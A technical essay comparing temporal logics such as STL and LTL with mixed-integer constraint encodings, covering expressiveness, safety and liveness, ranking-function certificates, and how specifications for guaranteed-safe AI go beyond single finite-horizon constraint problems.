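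Chen and colleagues claim that the operator makes their logic strictly more expressive than STL. To support this, they describe two signals, one positive for 10 of 20 time units and the other for 15, and assert that no STL formula holds for the first and fails for the second. This is wrong in discrete time, which their logic uses. The second signal must be positive at some step k where the first is not, so the STL formula "not positive exactly k steps from now" separates them. More generally, STL can express a count over a bounded interval as an "or" over sets of steps, as with the pump that may run 3 times. The operator makes such formulas much shorter, since the overvoltage rule written as an "or" has about 10^79 alternatives for each window. In the mixed-integer encoding, the count is a sum of truth variables that the encoding already contains.

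Cumulative-time STL cannot express the energy budget either. Over a fixed horizon, its formulas are still combinations of single-step predicates, so the triangle argument applies to them too. Its cumulative-time operator can limit how long the pump runs above a given power, but not the total energy the pump uses.

A formula in short notation can still contain a counting error. The window in the overvoltage formula runs from 0 to 600,000 inclusive, so it contains 600,001 samples. The formula requires the voltage to be low enough at 599,984 of them, so it tolerates 17 high samples instead of 16. Writing the constraint as a sum with the same limits would produce the same error.

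To express the budget itself, the logic needs arithmetic across time steps, and two extensions provide it by allowing linear constraints inside the formula. Buyukkocak and colleagues add an integral predicate, which in discrete time compares the sum of a quantity over a window with a threshold, and a derivative predicate, which does the same for the change between neighbouring steps. Each becomes the usual pair of big-M constraints, with the sum or the difference in place of the single value. The window moves with the surrounding temporal operators, so "always" in front of an integral predicate covers every window without extra state variables. *Combined Top-Down and Bottom-Up Approaches to Performance-guaranteed Integrated Task and Motion Planning* (2016) uses another logic, for teams of robots, in which linear inequalities can refer to the next and previous values of a variable, so the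 two-step budget can be written as "u plus the next u is at most 1".

### Does the system model belong to the specification?

A defender of temporal logic can reply that the comparison is unfair because it leaves out the system model. The tank obeys an equation such as h_{t+1} = h_t + inflow − outflow, which links two time steps. By the argument above, STL cannot express that equation either, but it does not need to, because the model supplies it. Smith and Leahy define the planning problem as a set of dynamics constraints together with a formula, and Buyukkocak and colleagues likewise give the solver x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t alongside the encoded formula. If the specification is the formula plus the model, one extra equation in the model can express the budget, and linear constraints have no advantage in expressive power.

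This reply works for planning. The solver receives one list of constraints and returns the same plans whether a constraint came from the model or from the formula. An operations researcher would not separate model constraints from formula constraints.

The division matters for verification because the verifier assumes whatever the world model contains and proves only what the specification contains. Suppose the valve opening may change by at most 0.25 per step. If the valve's motor cannot move any faster, this limit is a fact about the equipment and belongs in the model. If the motor can move faster but doing so would damage the pipes, the limit is a requirement and belongs in the specification. If an engineer writes that requirement into the model because STL has no predicate for it, the verifier assumes that the controller always obeys the limit, and the proof does not cover a controller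 that moves the valve faster.

A well-made accumulator avoids this problem. The equation s_{t+1} = s_t + u_t defines s without ruling out any pump schedule, while the limit on s stays in the formula, where the verifier has to prove it. The same approach works for the valve rule, where a variable stores the previous opening and a predicate limits the change from it. An auditor has to check that each added equation defines a new quantity without restricting the controller.

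## Do nested until operators add expressive power or only brevity?

One until formula can contain another, as in "p until (q until r)". Over trajectories of unbounded length, this nesting lets temporal logic describe sets of trajectories that it otherwise could not. Over a fixed horizon, nesting only makes the description shorter, and how much shorter depends on whether one compares the formula with the constraints a solver receives or with those a modeller writes.

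### Counting alarms

Suppose a monitoring system records one of three things at every step: an alarm, a response from an operator, or nothing. A requirement forbids three alarms without a response in between. Writing "next φ" for "φ is true at the following step", a trajectory violates the requirement exactly when this formula is true at step 0:

- eventually (alarm and next (nothing until (alarm and next (nothing until alarm))))

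One until contains another, so the formula has until depth 2. Etessami and Wilke (1996), in *An Until Hierarchy for Temporal Logic*, proved that no formula of until depth 1 can express the requirement, however many uses of "next" and "eventually" it contains. In general, forbidding k + 1 alarms without a response requires an until depth of k, so each extra level of nesting lets LTL describe sets that shallower formulas cannot.

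Their proof, which *An Until Hierarchy and Other Applications of an Ehrenfeucht–Fraïssé Game* (2000) gives in full, uses a game on two sequences. Here are two that work for three alarms, with A for an alarm, R for a response and a dot for nothing:

- V: A · · A · · A · · R · · A · · A · · R …
- W: A · · A · · R · · A · · A · · R …

V is W with an extra alarm and two dots in front. V violates the requirement and W satisfies it. Each sequence has a marker at step 0. A challenger tries to expose a difference between the sequences and a defender tries to hide it, with three kinds of move:

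- **Next:** both markers advance one step.
- **Eventually:** the challenger moves one marker to its current step or any later one, and the defender does the same with the other marker.
- **Until:** the players move as for "eventually". The challenger may then pull the defender's marker back to a step that it jumped over, and the defender must pull the challenger's marker back in the same way.

The challenger wins if the markers land on different events. The until move follows the definition of "φ until ψ", with ψ tested at the step where a marker lands and φ tested at the steps it passes over. Etessami and Wilke prove that the defender can survive a given supply of moves exactly when no formula with that supply of nested operators distinguishes the two sequences.

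Suppose the challenger has one until move and one other move. Jumping in V to the second alarm or beyond gains nothing, because the defender can choose a step in W from which the two futures are identical. The challenger does better to jump in W to the second alarm. The defender answers with the third alarm in V, where the futures are again identical, but this jump passes over more steps than the challenger's. The challenger pulls the defender's marker back to the dot just before V's second alarm, and the defender replies with the dot just before W's second alarm. From there V has two alarms before the next response and W has one, so the difference is one alarm closer. It is still four steps away, which is too far for the one remaining move to expose it.

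Each until move brings the challenger at most one alarm closer to the difference. The challenger cannot cover the remaining distance with "next" moves, because we can always choose sequences with more dots between events than the formula has other operators. Any formula of until depth 1 therefore has the same truth value on both sequences of some pair like V and W, even though only one of them meets the requirement.

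V and W are infinite, but Etessami and Wilke note that the proof also works if one cuts them off after enough steps. The hierarchy therefore requires trajectories to have no maximum length, but none of them has to be infinite. Adding past operators does not remove the hierarchy. "Since" is the backward-looking counterpart of until, so a formula can start at the middle alarm and count in both directions. With it, depth k suffices for 2k + 1 alarms, and depth k − 1 does not. *Nesting Until and Since in Linear Temporal Logic* (Thérien and Wilke, 2004) gives an algorithm that computes, for any LTL property of finite sequences, the smallest nesting depth of until and since that can express it.

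### What LTL can and cannot express over unbounded time

With unlimited nesting, LTL has the same expressive power as first-order logic over time steps. First-order logic has variables for steps, the relation "earlier than", and the quantifiers "there is a step" and "for every step". The tank's until formula becomes "there is a step k at which the valve is fully open, and at every step j earlier than k the level is at most 8". Hans Kamp proved the equivalence in 1968 for a logic with both until and since. *A Proof of Kamp's Theorem* (Rabinovich, 2014) gives a shorter proof and a procedure for translating any first-order formula with one free variable. Later work showed that formulas evaluated at the first step do not need past operators. *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2013) states this result for finite sequences.

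Translating a first-order formula into an equivalent LTL formula can make it much longer. Etessami and Wilke show that a first-order formula of length proportional to log k can forbid k alarms without a response, by repeatedly splitting a run of alarms at its middle. An LTL formula needs about k nested untils. Rabinovich explains that, in the worst case, no fixed tower of exponentials limits how much longer the LTL formula has to be. However, deciding whether any sequence satisfies a formula is far easier for LTL than for first-order logic.

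Some simple requirements cannot be expressed in either language. *Temporal Logic Can Be More Expressive* (Wolper, 1983) gives the example "p is true at every even step", with no condition on the odd steps. An engineer might need this for a controller that must read a sensor at every second step and may also read it in between. The formula "p is true now, and p always alternates between true and false" is too strict, because it rejects a sequence in which p is always true.

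To prove that every attempt fails, Wolper considers sequences in which p is false at exactly one step i. Suppose a formula contains n uses of "next". If i is larger than n, those operators cannot reach the failure from step 0. "Always", "eventually" and "until" can reach it, but the parts of the formula cannot distinguish the steps on the way, so these operators cannot count them. The formula therefore has the same truth value for every i above n. But the requirement holds when i is odd and fails when i is even, so the formula does not express it.

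As with the energy budget, an extra state variable solves the problem. Let s_0 = 1 and s_{t+1} = 1 − s_t, so that s is 1 at even steps and 0 at odd ones. The requirement is then "always (s at most 0 or p)". A richer logic also works. De Giacomo and Vardi combine LTL with regular expressions, which can describe repeating patterns such as "p, then anything, over and over". *Automata Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (Smith and Vardi, 2021) uses automata in place of the regular expressions. For both logics, deciding whether a formula is satisfiable is in the same complexity class as for LTL.

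The difficulty does not arise over a fixed horizon. If p_t is 1 when p is true at step t, then for N = 6 the requirement is p_0 = p_2 = p_4 = p_6 = 1. LTL can also express this, with "p, and next next p" and so on up to step 6.

### Unrolling a nested until

The until hierarchy also disappears over a fixed horizon. Take "p until (q until r)", where p could be "the inflow is at least 1", q "the level is at least 6" and r "the valve is fully open". A plan that satisfies the formula fills the tank, keeps it full and then releases the water, although it may skip either of the first two phases. Let j be the step at which the plan switches from p to "q until r", and k the step at which r is true. For N = 3, j and k must satisfy 0 ≤ j ≤ k ≤ 3, which leaves 10 choices:

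| j | k | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | r | | | |
| 0 | 1 | q | r | | |
| 1 | 1 | p | r | | |
| 0 | 2 | q | q | r | |
| 1 | 2 | p | q | r | |
| 2 | 2 | p | p | r | |
| 0 | 3 | q | q | q | r |
| 1 | 3 | p | q | q | r |
| 2 | 3 | p | p | q | r |
| 3 | 3 | p | p | p | r |

A trajectory satisfies the formula exactly when it meets all the conditions in at least one row. Blank cells impose no condition. The table uses only conditions at particular steps, joined by "and" and "or". LTL can write these without until, for example "r at step 2" as "next next r". The same method removes every until from any formula over a fixed horizon, so until depth 0 is always enough.

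Li, Vardi and Rozier (2022), in *Satisfiability checking for Mission-time LTL (MLTL)*, prove the corresponding result for a logic designed for aircraft, spacecraft and robots. Mission-time LTL puts whole-number time bounds on every operator and evaluates formulas on finite sequences. The paper's proof removes each until with the same step-by-step rule as the recursive encoding, using "next" to move to the following step. The alarm game gives no hierarchy here because the game's proof needs sequences with more dots than the formula has "next" operators, and over a fixed horizon a formula can have enough "next" operators to inspect every step.

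### One formula for every horizon

When the horizon grows from 3 to 4, the formula "p until (q until r)" stays the same, but the table gains five rows, one for each choice of j when k is 4. The first ten rows don't change, so a plan that satisfies the formula by step 3 still satisfies it with the longer horizon.

Nothing guarantees this when an engineer writes a separate constraint system for each horizon. The system for N = 3 could require the valve to open, and the system for N = 4 could require it to stay shut. An unrestricted family with one system for each horizon can even describe sets that no LTL formula can, such as the even-step requirement. But nobody can write down infinitely many unrelated systems, so in practice an engineer writes a rule that generates them, and that rule becomes the specification.

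A single formula also lets software prove results about trajectories of every finite length at once. *Another Look at LTL Modulo Theory over Finite and Infinite Traces* (Bombardelli, Cimatti and colleagues) turns the negation of a formula into an automaton, a simple machine that follows the system's trajectory and reaches a special state if the trajectory violates the formula. If the combined system and automaton can never reach that state, every finite trajectory satisfies the formula. Solving the constraint systems for N = 1, 2, 3 and so on could find a violation, but it could not prove that none exists without an additional argument that longer horizons cannot introduce one.

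Their method covers real-valued variables, for which the search for a proof may never end. Its predicates can compare a variable with its next value, as in "the level always rises". A formula that makes this comparison needs a convention for the last step, where there is no next value, even if the formula covers every horizon. Bombardelli and colleagues substitute a default value, acknowledge that the choice is arbitrary, and recommend writing the formula so that it compares values only if a next step exists.

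### How much shorter is the formula?

A formula with d nested untils has d switching steps in order, which can be chosen from steps 0 to N in C(N + d, d) ways, the number of ways to pick d items from N + d. For N = 50 and d = 4 this is 316,251, which would make the table above unusable. The recursive encoding avoids the table by giving each until one truth variable at each step. This takes 4 × 51 = 204 variables, plus 255 binaries for the five predicates. With ten nested untils there are more than 75 billion choices, but the encoding needs only 510 until variables and 561 predicate binaries. A nested formula is therefore far shorter than a list of alternatives, but only about N times shorter than a well-designed constraint system.

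The number of variables is also a poor guide to how long a solver takes. Kurtz and Lin (2022) encode an "or" with m alternatives using about log₂(m + 1) binaries. For "always a and eventually b" over 86,400 steps, this reduces the number of binaries from 172,800 to 17, although the system still needs inequalities for every step. In their 2021 paper, they instead added binaries to get a tighter relaxation. For a robot that had to visit six types of waypoint on a grid, the larger encoding cut the time to find the best path from 1 hour 25 minutes to 26 seconds.

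Time bounds produce a much larger gap in length, because people write them in digits. "Always h at most 8 within 0 to 86,400" covers a day sampled once per second, and its encoding has 86,401 inequalities, one for each sampled level. Adding a zero to the bound makes the formula one character longer and the encoding ten times as long, so the encoding can be exponentially longer than the formula. This is true of any encoding whose constraints describe the trajectory directly, because h_5000 is unrestricted unless it appears in the constraints.

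A translation could try to avoid the long trajectory by preserving only whether any trajectory satisfies the formula. This is easy in the example, where the single inequality h ≤ 8 has a solution exactly when the whole formula does. Complexity theory shows that no fast method can do this for every formula.

The satisfiability problem is to decide whether any trajectory satisfies a given formula. De Giacomo and Vardi report that it is PSPACE-complete for LTL over finite sequences, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory polynomial in the input's length. They show the hardness by translating a standard planning problem into LTL. Li and colleagues prove that satisfiability is NEXPTIME-complete for mission-time LTL, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose yes answers have a proof that a computer can check in exponential time.

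The extra difficulty again comes from writing time bounds in digits. Li and colleagues encode a computer's run as a long sequence of symbols, where each row of 2^k symbols records the machine's memory at one moment. A formula has to compare each symbol with those at the same place in the next row, 2^k steps later. Plain LTL would need 2^k uses of "next" for this, but in mission-time LTL the number of digits needed to write the distance is only proportional to k. A short formula can therefore force any satisfying trajectory to record an exponentially long computation.

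Deciding whether a mixed-integer constraint system has a solution is in NP, the class of problems whose yes answers have a short proof that a computer can check quickly. With binary variables, the proof is a list of their values, since a linear program can then find the rest. If a polynomial-time translation turned every mission-time LTL formula into a constraint system with the same answer, satisfiability for mission-time LTL would also be in NP. That is impossible, because the problem is NEXPTIME-hard and NP is known to differ from NEXPTIME. The argument is weaker for PSPACE-hard problems, because nobody has proved that PSPACE differs from NP, though most researchers expect that it does.

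| Logic | Satisfiability | Polynomial-time translation to mixed-integer constraints |
|---|---|---|
| LTL over finite sequences | PSPACE-complete | exists only if NP = PSPACE |
| Mission-time LTL with every interval starting at 0 | PSPACE-complete | exists only if NP = PSPACE |
| Mission-time LTL | NEXPTIME-complete | impossible |

The middle row matters because formulas whose intervals all start at 0, such as "always within 0 to 86,400", are more common in practice, according to Li and colleagues. The unconditional result therefore depends on formulas that engineers write less often. The results also depend on writing time bounds in digits. If the input lists each time step of the horizon instead, a temporal formula with linear predicates has an encoding of polynomial size, and planning for a linear system is in NP. Kurtz and Lin note in the 2022 paper that planning from STL formulas is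 NP-hard, so neither language has an advantage in that case.

### Indexed constraints

An operations researcher would reply that an algebraic modelling language such as AMPL or JuMP can state all 86,401 inequalities in one line, "h[t] ≤ 8 for all t from 0 to 86,400". That line is as short as the temporal formula and, like the formula, grows by one character when the time bound gains a zero. Researchers in temporal logic use the same shorthand. Kurtz and Lin, for example, state many of their constraints "for all t".

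The objection covers nested untils as well. Let p_t, q_t and r_t be 0-1 variables that force the corresponding condition at step t when they equal 1. With a 0-1 variable w_t for "q until r" and another, u_t, for the whole formula, these seven lines encode "p until (q until r)" over any horizon N:

- w_t ≤ r_t + q_t, for all t from 0 to N − 1
- w_t ≤ r_t + w_{t+1}, for all t from 0 to N − 1
- w_N ≤ r_N
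- u_t ≤ w_t + p_t, for all t from 0 to N − 1
- u_t ≤ w_t + u_{t+1}, for all t from 0 to N − 1
- u_N ≤ w_N
- u_0 = 1

If w_t is 1, the first two lines require that either r holds at step t, or q holds at step t and w_{t+1} is 1. The lines for u work the same way. N appears only as a parameter, so these seven lines generate a system for every horizon, and the systems agree with one another. Each further until adds three lines.

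Much of temporal logic's brevity therefore comes from indexing. The complexity result for mission-time LTL does not change this, because it compares formulas with expanded constraints, not with templates. Indexing can also express requirements that LTL cannot. For example, "p[2t] = 1 for all t from 0 to N/2" states the even-step requirement for every even N, and a sum over t states the energy budget. In this respect, a template resembles first-order logic over time steps with arithmetic added.

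That freedom makes templates harder to analyse. An algorithm can decide whether any finite sequence satisfies an LTL formula, and whether two LTL formulas agree on every finite sequence, but no algorithm can decide for every template whether its constraints have a solution for some N. A template with two indices can describe every cell of a computer's memory at every step, so such an algorithm could decide whether any program eventually halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible. LTL has less of an advantage in verification, where the formula comes with a model of the system, because questions about all lengths can become undecidable if that model has real-valued variables.

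The template also requires the modeller to handle the end of the horizon. Without the line w_N ≤ r_N, the solver can set w_N to 1 even if r is false at step N. It would then accept a plan in which q holds throughout and the valve never opens. A formula avoids this mistake because the definition of until includes the end condition, provided everyone uses the same definition. Under the definition in Wolper's 1983 paper, for instance, "φ until ψ" is true if φ holds forever, even if ψ never does.

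## Can constraints over a finite horizon express liveness?

The usual definition of until, unlike Wolper's, makes "h at most 8 until v reaches 1" false if the valve never opens. If the requirement has a deadline, a record of the tank up to that deadline shows whether the valve opened in time. Without a deadline, no finite record can show that the valve never opens, because it may still open later.

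"The valve eventually opens" is a liveness property. Constraints over a fixed horizon can express only one liveness property, the trivial one that every trajectory satisfies. Linear constraints can still help to prove liveness, but their unknowns must then be the coefficients of a proof rather than the states of the tank.

### Safety and liveness

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a property as a set of infinite trajectories. (A run that stops becomes infinite by repeating its final state.) They define two classes:

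- **Safety property:** every trajectory that violates it has a finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy it.
- **Liveness property:** every finite beginning has at least one continuation that satisfies it.

"Always h at most 8" is a safety property, because once the level reaches 9, nothing that happens later can undo the violation. "The valve eventually opens" and "the valve opens infinitely often" are both liveness properties, although no single event can satisfy the second.

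Without time bounds, the tank formula combines a safety property, that the level never exceeds 8 before the valve has fully opened, with a liveness property, that the valve eventually opens fully. The formula as a whole belongs to neither class. The safety part alone is Wolper's version of until. Alpern and Schneider also use until as an example, and prove that every property combines a safety property and a liveness property.

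**Theorem.** Every property of trajectories is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property.

*Proof.* Call the original property P, and let S be the set of trajectories whose finite beginnings all have a continuation in P. A trajectory outside S has a finite beginning with no continuation in P, and every trajectory with that beginning is also outside S, so S is a safety property. Let L consist of P and everything outside S. P lies in both S and L, and any trajectory in both must be in P, so P is their intersection. L is a liveness property because every finite beginning has a continuation in L. If a beginning has a continuation in P, that continuation is in L. Otherwise, all its continuations are outside S and therefore in L.

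The distinction between safety and liveness matters because they need different proofs. A safety proof uses a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves, while a liveness proof uses a quantity that keeps falling but cannot fall forever.

Liveness properties can also contradict each other. "From some step on, the valve stays open" and "from some step on, the valve stays shut" are both liveness properties, but no trajectory satisfies both.

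### What a fixed horizon leaves out

**Claim.** If a liveness property depends only on the states at steps 0 to N, every trajectory satisfies it.

*Proof.* Suppose some trajectory violates the property. Every other trajectory with the same states at steps 0 to N also violates it, because the property doesn't depend on later states. This finite beginning therefore has no continuation that satisfies the property, which contradicts the definition of liveness.

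The proof does not use linearity, so nonlinear constraints or extra integer variables would not help express liveness. Neither would an infinite family of constraint systems, one for each horizon, that must all hold. A trajectory that violates the family violates at least one member, so the violation occurs within a finite number of steps. By contrast, a trajectory satisfies "eventually" if it meets the deadline "by step N" for at least one N.

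The mixed-integer encoding therefore replaces "eventually" with "by step N", which is a stronger requirement. With N = 3, it rejects a trajectory on which the valve first opens at step 4. This matters little when a planner needs only one plan in which the valve opens once. Any such plan opens the valve at some finite step, so the planner can raise N until it finds one, although the search never ends if no plan exists. For recurring events, there may be no large enough N. A valve that opens only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on opens infinitely often, but the gaps eventually exceed any fixed N.

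Adding a deadline also changes the class of the property. Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, observes that "something good will happen eventually" is a classical liveness property, while the same requirement with a time limit has many characteristics of safety. In discrete time, the requirement with a time limit is a safety property. If an alarm sounds at step 5 and the valve has to open within 3 steps, a valve that is still shut at step 8 violates the requirement, whatever happens afterwards.

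### A valve that never opens

Many controllers use model predictive control, which makes a new plan at every step and carries out only the first step of each plan, to correct for disturbances and errors in the model. This can go wrong if the constraints require each new plan to open the valve within its first 3 steps.

Suppose the controller also tries to keep the level as high as possible. Opening the valve releases water, so the best plan opens it at the last permitted step:

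| Current step | Opening in the new plan | What the controller does now |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | step 3 | keeps the valve shut |
| 1 | step 4 | keeps the valve shut |
| 2 | step 5 | keeps the valve shut |
| 3 | step 6 | keeps the valve shut |

The pattern continues forever, so the valve never opens, even though every plan satisfies its constraints. Checking each plan separately would not reveal the fault, which lies in how the controller joins the plans.

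The remedy is to carry the deadline over from each step to the next. At step 1 the constraint becomes "the valve opens within 2 steps", at step 2 "within 1 step", and at step 3 the valve has to open immediately. If the model is exact, each of these problems has a solution, because the rest of the previous plan still satisfies the constraints.

Raman and colleagues achieve this by keeping past states and inputs in the problem as fixed values and applying the formula to the whole trajectory so far. For a requirement "always φ", where φ has a finite horizon H, they plan 2H steps at a time and keep up to H earlier inputs fixed. If the requirement is "whenever an alarm sounds, the valve opens within 3 steps", each alarm then keeps its own deadline. They prove that the infinite trajectory satisfies "always φ" as long as the solver finds a plan at every step. This condition can fail because new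 alarms can make the next problem unsolvable. The proof also assumes exact predictions of the disturbances over the planning horizon.

A common way to plan for unbounded time is to require a trajectory that ends in a repeating loop. Raman and colleagues use binary variables to choose an earlier step and constrain the last state, x_N, to equal the state at that step. A finite list of states then describes an infinite trajectory, and the valve opens infinitely often if it opens during the loop. (This is consistent with the claim above, because repeating the loop determines every state after step N.) If the system has finitely many states and N is large enough, a search restricted to loops still finds a solution whenever one exists. With real-valued states, the restriction can exclude every solution. If x starts at 1 and halves at each step, it stays positive forever but never repeats a value.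 A planner restricted to loops therefore finds no plan for "always x above 0", even though the system's only trajectory satisfies it. Bombardelli and colleagues point out the same difficulty in verification. The halving trajectory violates "eventually x at most 0", but a search for looping counterexamples would miss it.

### Solving for a proof

When the controller carries its deadline over, the number of steps left falls from 3 to 0, but in the faulty version it stays at 3. To prove that something eventually happens, it is enough to find a quantity that must keep falling until it does and cannot fall forever. Linear programming can often find one.

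Suppose the tank's level starts at 12 or below and falls by at least 1 per step while it is above 2. If the level stayed above 2 from step 0 through step 9, it would fall by at least 10 and be at most 2 at step 10. The level therefore reaches 2 or lower within 10 steps.

The quantity h − 2 is a ranking function for this system. Ben-Amram, in *Ranking Functions for Linear-Constraint Loops*, defines a linear ranking function as a linear expression ρ in the state that meets two conditions for every step from a state x to a next state x′ while the process is still running:

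- ρ(x) ≥ 0
- ρ(x) ≥ ρ(x′) + 1

Both conditions concern a single step, so checking them does not require a horizon. If nobody knows the starting level and the tank has no top, h − 2 still proves that the level eventually reaches 2, although no single deadline works for every starting level. Bombardelli and colleagues explain that if a system has finitely many states and q always holds from some step on, there is a fixed limit on how many times q can fail. In an infinite system, they note, there may be no such limit, because the number of failures can depend on a parameter with no fixed initial value.

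To search for a ranking function, let ρ(h) = a h + b, where a and b are unknown. Writing h′ for the next level, the draining tank's steps satisfy:

- h ≥ 2
- h − h′ ≥ 1

("Above 2" has become "at least 2", which only adds steps for the function to cover.) For every pair of levels that satisfies these inequalities, we need:

- a h + b ≥ 0
- a h − a h′ ≥ 1

This is not yet a linear program, because there are infinitely many pairs of levels and the unknown a is multiplied by h. Farkas' lemma solves both problems. By this lemma, if a list of linear inequalities has a solution, another linear inequality follows from the list exactly when we can derive it by multiplying the listed inequalities by non-negative numbers, adding them, and weakening the constant if necessary. We can therefore search for the multipliers.

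For a h + b ≥ 0, call the multipliers y_1 and y_2. The weighted sum of the tank's two inequalities is y_1 h + y_2 (h − h′) ≥ 2y_1 + y_2. Its left side has to equal a h, and its constant has to be at least −b:

- y_1 + y_2 = a
- y_2 = 0
- 2y_1 + y_2 ≥ −b

For a h − a h′ ≥ 1, with multipliers w_1 and w_2, the same steps give:

- w_1 + w_2 = a
- w_2 = a
- 2w_1 + w_2 ≥ 1

The constraints no longer contain the levels and are linear in a, b and the four multipliers. They simplify to a ≥ 1 and b ≥ −2a. Taking a = 1 and b = −2 gives the ranking function h − 2. The program has no variable for any time step, so its size does not depend on how long the tank takes to drain.

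According to Ben-Amram, several researchers found this reduction independently. Sohn and Van Gelder used it for logic programs, Feautrier used it for scheduling parallel computations, and Podelski and Rybalchenko used it in 2004 for loops in ordinary programs. If the variables are rational or real, the method finds a linear ranking function in polynomial time whenever one exists, even if the loop has several branches.

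Whole-number variables make the problem coNP-hard. Ben-Amram gives the example of a loop that runs while x_2 ≤ x_1 and x_1 + x_2 ≥ 1 and replaces x_2 with x_2 − 2x_1 + 1 on each pass. If both variables are whole numbers, x_1 is at least 1, so x_2 falls on each pass and the loop ends. If both equal one half, x_2 stays the same and the loop runs forever. A linear program that allows fractions therefore finds no ranking function, although one exists for whole numbers.

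A process may terminate even if we fail to find a linear ranking function for it. For example, if a tank refills for each new batch, its level rises again, but the number of remaining batches falls. A proof can then use an ordered list of functions, where a later one may rise whenever an earlier one falls. Linear programming can find such lists too. Nonlinear systems are much harder. Zhu and Kincaid note in *Breaking the Mold* that no algorithm can always decide even whether a given function is a ranking function for a loop with nonlinear integer arithmetic.

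The draining tank can fairly count as a success for linear constraints. The linear program's solution consists of a = 1, b = −2 and some multipliers, but the program doesn't contain the property these values are used to prove. An engineer has to state that property separately, and "eventually h at most 2" states it precisely.

### Certificates for other temporal formulas

Ranking functions can prove any LTL formula, not just "eventually". Software first turns the negation of the formula into an automaton, as in the method of Bombardelli and colleagues for finite trajectories. The automaton can visit marked states infinitely often on exactly those trajectories that violate the formula. The ranking function must never rise, and it must fall at every step that leaves a marked state. Since it cannot fall forever, the automaton visits marked states only finitely often, so no trajectory of the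 system violates the formula.

In *Neural Model Checking*, Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2024) use a neural network as the ranking function for digital circuits. They train it on random runs of the circuit, then use a satisfiability solver to check the conditions for every possible step. If the solver finds a step that violates a condition, they can retrain the network on it. A badly trained network wastes time, but it cannot lead to a false proof if the solver works correctly.

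Giacobbe and colleagues tested the method on 194 standard hardware verification problems. For time limits below five hours, it solved on average 60 per cent more problems than the academic tool ABC, 34 per cent more than the academic tool nuXmv, and 11 per cent more than the leading commercial tool. Circuits have finitely many states, so exhaustive methods could in principle settle these problems too. The method's benefit is speed, which matters because engineers, they report, often check only a bounded horizon when full verification takes too long.

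Physical systems have infinitely many states and are often subject to random disturbances. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) surveys certificates for these systems. A certificate is a function of the state whose existence proves that the system satisfies a temporal property. Many certificates are supermartingales, meaning that their expected value at the next step is never higher than their current value.

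For example, suppose that while the tank's level is above 2, it falls by 2 with probability 3/4 and otherwise rises by 2, or to the top if that is nearer. The expected fall is at least 1 per step. The level starts at 12 or below and cannot become negative, so the expected time to reach 2 or lower is at most 12 steps. The level therefore eventually gets there with probability 1, but "by step N" can fail for every N, because a tank that starts full stays full for N steps with probability (1/4)^N. An engineer can still obtain a deadline that holds with high probability, since by Markov's inequality the chance that draining takes 120 steps or more is at most 10 per cent.

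Two papers from spring 2025 extend such certificates to the omega-regular properties, a class that contains every LTL property and others such as the even-step requirement. *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (2025) and *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (2025) each claim the first supermartingale certificate that bounds the probability of satisfying any property in this class. The latter paper automates the search for certificates when the system has polynomial dynamics, but its experiments cover only random walks, so they are little evidence of how well it would work on an industrial plant. Abate also notes that researchers know less about when a certificate must exist than about what it proves. A failed search may therefore leave the question open.

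### Is "eventually" useful without a deadline?

Most requirements on physical equipment should include a deadline rather than be pure liveness properties. A relief valve that opens after a thousand years satisfies "eventually", and no test can show a violation. Once the specification contains a deadline, constraints over a finite horizon can express it. Even the proof that the draining tank eventually reaches 2 gave a deadline of 10 steps.

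Liveness is more useful in assumptions. Suppose the valve's controller sends commands over a shared network, which guarantees only that it will eventually deliver every waiting message. This is a fairness assumption. Without it, the verifier will report a counterexample in which the network never delivers the command, and the engineer will learn nothing about the controller.

The engineer could instead assume that every message arrives within 3 steps, but then the proof would not cover a network that takes 4. An assumption should be as weak as the proof allows, so that the proof covers more situations, and the fairness assumption covers every finite delay. But the proof then shows only that the valve eventually opens. A requirement should be strong enough to protect the equipment, and eventual opening is too weak for a relief valve on its own. The proof does rule out some design errors at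 any network speed, such as two components that each wait forever for the other to act.

Liveness also suits systems with no natural horizon. For example, a server might run indefinitely and answer one request per step, in order of arrival. If the queue can grow without limit, "every request gets an answer within N steps" is false for every N, but "every request eventually gets an answer" is true. The number of requests ahead of a given request is a ranking function, since it falls by 1 at each step. It also gives a deadline that depends on the state, because a request with n others ahead of it gets an answer within n + 1 steps.

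## Which guarantees sought for AI systems go beyond one finite-horizon constraint problem?

A planner for the tank needs only one acceptable trajectory and can find it by solving a single constraint problem. But a safety guarantee for an AI system has to cover every trajectory that might occur, and these depend on the weather, other people and the system's own later decisions.

Dalrymple and colleagues' formal definition of guaranteed-safe AI therefore applies the safety specification to a policy, a rule that assigns to each history of observations and actions a probability distribution over the next action. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy and a world model, and the verifier computes or estimates that number. An LTL or STL formula, by contrast, is true or false of one trajectory. It can define a violation, but the specification also needs a way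 to combine the results for all trajectories, such as taking the probability of a violation.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has published two versions of its Safeguarded AI thesis, one by David Dalrymple in 2024 and one by Ammann in May 2026. Dalrymple defines specifications as predicates about counterfactual probabilities. For example, the probability that someone is harmed who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing must be below 1 in 10,000. He also asks for bounds that hold for every member of an infinite family of starting conditions. Ammann keeps the comparison with doing nothing and adds temporal logic to the definition. Both aim to cover continuous as well as discrete systems.

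Besides unlimited time, these requirements involve unknown disturbances, behaviour between samples, probability, and comparison with a baseline, all of which are hard to handle by searching for one acceptable trajectory.

### Every disturbance

Suppose the next level is h_1 = h_0 + w, where the disturbance w can be anything between −1 and 1, and h_1 must be at most 8. If an engineer adds w to the constraint system as another variable, the solver can choose its value. It will accept h_0 = 9, because w = −1 brings the level down to 8. For a guarantee, the inequality must hold for every w, including the worst case w = 1, so the correct constraint is h_0 ≤ 7.

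Temporal operators do not supply the words "for every w". "Always" covers the time steps of one trajectory, not the possible disturbances. In verification, the missing quantifier comes from the question that surrounds the formula, which is whether all of the system's trajectories satisfy it. (Branching-time logics such as computation tree logic do have operators for "on every path" and "on some path".)

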